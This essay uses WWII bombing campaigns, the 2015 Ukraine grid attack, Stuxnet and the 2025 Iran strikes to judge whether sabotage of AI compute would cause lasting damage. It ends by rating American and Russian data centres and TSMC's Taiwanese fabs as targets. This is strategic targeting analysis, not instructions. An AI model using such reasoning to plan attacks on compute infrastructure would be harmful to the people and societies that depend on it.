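Past campaigns against industry can test the claim that sabotage only causes delays. World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids* describes how American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town with five ball-bearing factories, in August 1943. The town looked like an ideal bottleneck because nearly every machine with moving parts needs bearings, and the area made about half of Germany's supply.

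The best evidence of what happened is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), for which American investigators examined German records and questioned German officials. After the first raid, output at Schweinfurt fell to 35% of its earlier level. But the bombers lost 36 of 200 aircraft in that raid and 62 of 228 in a second one in October, and did not return for four months. Germany used the time to spread production over other sites, redesign equipment to need fewer or different bearings, and draw on its stocks. Machine tools also survived much better than the buildings. By the autumn of 1944, output was back to its level before the raids, and the investigators found no measurable effect on essential war production.

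Aircraft production recovered even more strongly. From February 1944, the Allies bombed every German aircraft plant they knew of. Germany moved the work to many smaller sites and concentrated on fighters, which are simpler to build than bombers. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, it produced 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, before the attacks on the plants began. It might have built more without the bombing. The smaller sites were less efficient, and they depended on railways that the Allies later bombed.

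### The campaign against German fuel

Many of those new aircraft could not fly for lack of fuel, because in May 1944 the Allies had also begun bombing the German plants that made synthetic fuel from coal. Monthly output of aviation gasoline from these plants fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September, according to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*. Production recovered slightly that winter but never came near its old level.

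Germany tried to respond as it had before, putting up to 350,000 people to work repairing the plants and building underground ones. But fuel came from a few large plants, and some of their processes were hard to divide among smaller sites, according to Canisius University. Germany also could not import enough oil. It had bought about 60% of its oil abroad in 1938, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell*. Its main wartime supplier was Romania, and the Soviet army captured the Romanian oilfields in August 1944.

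The Allies also kept coming back. The record of Leuna, the largest plant, illustrates why they had to:

| Date in 1944 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | The first raid stops production |
| About 22 May | Partial production resumes |
| 28 May | A second raid stops it again |
| Early July | Output reaches 75% of capacity |
| 7 July | A raid stops production for two days |
| 19 July | Output reaches 53% of capacity |
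| 20 July | A raid stops production for three days |
| 28 and 29 July | Raids close the plant, and others keep it closed until October |

The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, and its production averaged 9% of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. If they had stopped after the second raid, the plant would have been close to full production within weeks.

The Allies dropped 208,566 tons of bombs on oil targets in 651 attacks, about 17 times the tonnage they dropped on the bearing industry. Only about 15% of those bombs hit their targets. Modern weapons are far more accurate, so one strike can now do damage that once took many, but the attacker still has to strike again if the owner can rebuild.

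### Ukraine's grid and Iran's centrifuges

Sabotage by software has a similar record. On 23 December 2015, intruders switched off substations at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how staff restored supply within hours by switching equipment back on by hand. The intruders had also damaged the computers that controlled the grid remotely, and an American government alert said two months later that the companies were still working under constraints. Power returned quickly because the lines were intact and staff could work without the computers, but a data centre has no manual substitute for its computers.

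Missiles have since done much more lasting harm to the same grid. The International Energy Agency reported in 2024 that Ukraine had lost more than two thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation. Russia achieved that with repeated attacks over more than two years.

Stuxnet, malware that experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known attempt to slow a strategic programme with software. It damaged centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the whole cyber campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons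 Effective?*, disputes this because Iran kept increasing its enrichment of uranium and learned to protect its plants better. Officials had a reason to exaggerate their success, and Iran could make its own centrifuges, so a delay of months seems more likely than one of years.

The June 2025 strikes on Iran used far more force. After more than a week of Israeli attacks, American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in their arsenal on the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Estimates of the setback varied widely:

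| Source | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| Early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked to the press | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iran could be enriching uranium again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman, 2 July | One to two years, probably closer to two |
| Director of the CIA | Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites |

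These estimates measure different things, so they do not all contradict one another. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant might take years, while starting a few surviving centrifuges might take months. The speed of recovery also depended heavily on whether Iran still had some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which IAEA inspectors could not check after the strikes. If it did, most of the work of making weapons material was already done. A trained AI model is similar, because it can also survive the loss of the machines that produced it. Nobody can now compare the estimates with an undisturbed recovery, because a new war began in February 2026.

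### Would the damage to AI compute last?

The German fuel campaign caused lasting damage because the attackers kept returning, the plants had no good substitute, and Germany had lost its outside supply. Bearings and aircraft met none of these conditions fully. The conditions differ a great deal between the main targets in AI:

| Target | Can the attacker keep striking? | Is there a substitute? | Is there an outside supply? |
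|---|---|---|---|
| American data centres | Only in a general war | Yes, chips at surviving sites | Yes, while Asian factories work |
| Russian data centres | Yes, while the war with Ukraine lasts | Partly, with Chinese chips or foreign data centres | No legal supply of Nvidia chips |
| TSMC's plants in Taiwan | China probably could, at the risk of war with the United States | Very little | Not on a comparable scale |

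An attack on American data centres would resemble the raids on aircraft plants, because the owners could install new chips in other buildings. If accelerators often survive when their buildings are destroyed, as German machine tools did, the owners could also recover some of the most expensive equipment. Accelerators are more delicate than lathes, though, so they may survive less often.

Russia comes closest to Germany's position in 1944. Chinese accelerators run finished models well enough but are worse for training large ones, so Russia might keep its AI services while falling further behind in developing new models.

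TSMC's Taiwanese plants most resemble Germany's wartime fuel industry, because they are few and large, and nobody can divide their work among small workshops. An attacker might not need to attack again for a long time, since rebuilding takes years and repairs would be visible. But the loss would take longer to have an effect, because accelerators already installed would keep working for years, whereas German aircraft used up their fuel and stopped flying within months of the attacks on it.
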